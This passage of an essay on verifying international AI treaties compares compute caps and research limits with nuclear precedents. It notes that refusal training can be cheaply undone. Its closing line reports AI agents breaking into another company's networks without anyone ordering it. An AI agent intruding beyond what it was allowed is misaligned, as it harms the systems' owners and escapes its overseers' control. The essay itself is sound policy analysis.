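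Companies and armies won't want foreigners to read their code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, therefore suggests installing recording hardware in data centres and building a separate centre, checked by both sides, that could examine secret material without revealing it. It concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

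None of these measures works on chips that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a cheat who develops a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster and then uses it in a big training run at a monitored site. Inspectors who review the run might recognise the method, but if the cheat also trains the model in secret, they have no run to review. MIRI's team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so interviews and whistleblowers might still expose the project. But whistleblowers need a safe place to go, which some governments deny them.

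### Denatured plutonium, 1946

In the first months of the nuclear age, an American committee had to separate useful nuclear work from dangerous work. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired it, and David Lilienthal led its consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police countries that ran their own nuclear plants, because the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess at a country's intentions.

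The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore divided nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. An international authority would control uranium mining and run the plants that made bomb material. Countries could do the safe work themselves, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine. A national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its owners meant to do with it, so inspectors would only have to find it. A cap on computing power has the same advantage, because inspectors could identify a violation without having to judge intent.

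The safe list was longer because the consultants counted on "denatured" fuel. They expected that uranium or plutonium mixed with another form of the same element would still run a reactor but make a poor explosive, so countries could have their own power reactors. Within weeks, scientists from the wartime bomb project warned publicly that denaturing could not provide safety by itself. It has worked reasonably well for uranium, because a bomb-maker needs an enrichment plant to undo it, but it failed for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of the supposed denaturant.

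Filtering a general model's training data or teaching it to refuse requests denatures it in much the same sense. A cheat could undo the treatment without an industrial plant. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered protein model for less than $80. A treaty that exempted large models because of such treatment would repeat the mistake about plutonium, and cheating would cost far less. AlphaFold is more like the medical tracer, because it has no hacking ability to restore.

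The United States presented a revised version of the scheme, with tougher penalties, to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, rejected it.

### A year's warning in Iran

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers allowed the disputed activity, uranium enrichment, within limits meant to keep it far enough from a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for most power stations and about 90 percent for weapons. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years.

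The 3.67 percent cap is less protective than it sounds, because enriching natural uranium to that level takes roughly 70 percent of the work of enriching it to 90 percent. The agreement therefore also limited how much enriched uranium Iran could keep and how many centrifuges could make it. The permitted stock would have yielded only about a quarter of the material for one bomb. The American government estimated that the limits together lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb, from two or three months to about a year, giving other countries more time to respond.

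Negotiators of an AI agreement could use the same method, and MIRI's draft partly does. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations. A monitored site with 100,000 of these chips could get there in under three hours if it ignored the rules. MIRI deliberately set this limit low, so exceeding it wouldn't in itself be a catastrophe. The same site could reach even Aguirre's limit of 10^27 in only about four months.

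The time needed to reach a given level of AI on unmonitored chips also falls each year. The draft cites an estimate that the computing required has fallen by a factor of three annually, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. At that rate, 10^22 operations, which the 16 unmonitored chips can perform in a week, would achieve as much after a little over four years as 10^24 do now. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computing.

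Software is also harder to inspect than uranium in other ways. A country can keep a copy of a model it hands over, whereas Iran parted with most of its enriched uranium by shipping it to Russia. A deleted training run leaves nothing like the particles from enrichment, which inspectors can wipe off a wall and analyse years later. Instruments can measure whether uranium is enriched to 3.67 percent, but none can measure how general a model is.

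The Iran nuclear deal did not last, even though inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent. Alexander mentions the deal's short life when he argues that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The halt MIRI proposes might have to last longer.

### If someone breaks the deal

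Under MIRI's draft, members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft concedes that leaving existing chips in place may make breakout too quick for anyone to stop. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but nobody could use the chips for permitted AI either.

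Plan A would enforce the agreement by threatening to destroy data centres. Kokotajlo's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that if the United States destroyed China's new computers, China would destroy America's. This is meant to deter both countries, but the threat becomes less believable as their economies come to depend on those computers. An American president might well tolerate a modest violation to avoid wrecking the economy.

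*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a LessWrong post by one of the scenario's writers, ranks the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects. *additional research for plan a* reports a related criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the growing stock of computers "dry tinder" because companies could switch it to dangerous research as soon as the rules lapsed. The LessWrong post suggests a version that mainly limits the number of chips. This would be easier to enforce and would leave fewer chips available for dangerous research if the deal collapsed, but it would give up much of the growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

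### Research that needs few chips

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong thinks Plan A should control knowledge of AI methods rather than data centres. If scientists can go on publishing, one of them may find a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on a modest computer, and inspecting giant data centres would then be pointless. The reader would restrict the knowledge to researchers with security clearances and punish leaks, much as governments do with nuclear weapon designs.

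Kokotajlo's group replied that Plan A does include measures to slow the discovery of better methods, and that banning researchers from talking would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Publication would also improve the plan's rules, and *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as the main mechanism for deciding on the regulation. Another commenter warned that if American and Chinese officials kept the efficient method secret between them, each side could use it in a project hidden from the other.

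Kokotajlo has a more general reply to people who fear small secret projects. He argues that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could do it in a few months, so having no agreement is even more dangerous. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't make a hidden cluster any easier to find.

### Power for the inspectors

A government that knows where every large cluster is, approves training runs and keeps track of researchers could abuse those powers. Aguirre acknowledges that his scheme looks rather like nationalising computing power. He replies that the chips need only report how much computing they do, not what they compute, and that they could require permission from several authorities, so that no single authority could switch them on or off. MIRI's team argues that without an agreement, one to ten people might control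 a superintelligence.

That comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone else will compare the treaty with the present and see that it adds a lot of state power. MIRI's draft also initially gives the United States and China a veto over every important decision, so other countries may see the arrangement as a cartel. Plan A would publish the training logs for everyone and let each country regulate its own companies, but it also gives the other members little real say.

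### Cures that come later

Aguirre admits that his limits would delay cures for diseases and calls this a real drawback. He answers that specialised tools already give scientists much of what they want, and that people can still build more powerful AI later but can't undo a catastrophe. His answer leaves out the people who would die waiting for those cures. How serious this omission is depends on how much faster general AI would find the cures, which nobody knows.

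MIRI's proposed halt would give up the most benefits, though Kokotajlo thinks that even if progress stopped today, people would spend 20 years finding uses for existing models, with effects comparable to the internet's. He and his colleagues expect Plan A to bring faster growth than any country has ever had. The loudest objection to Plan A in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to accept the losses from a slowdown.

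### Who would sign

MIRI's team acknowledges that governments don't yet have the will for its treaty. It proposes starting with easier steps, such as sharing information, and having a text ready in case a crisis makes governments more willing. One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that a crisis would lead to a treaty at all, arguing that politicians who feared AI companies would find it simpler and more popular to take them over. Kokotajlo now thinks the *AI 2040* plan relied too much on China. He would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

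American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI but issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima promise limits how armies use AI, but it does not restrict what anyone may build or provide for inspections. A treaty on narrow AI would have to do both.

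A hotline for AI incidents could be an easier first step. If one country's AI agents broke into another's networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, the first country would have to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion.
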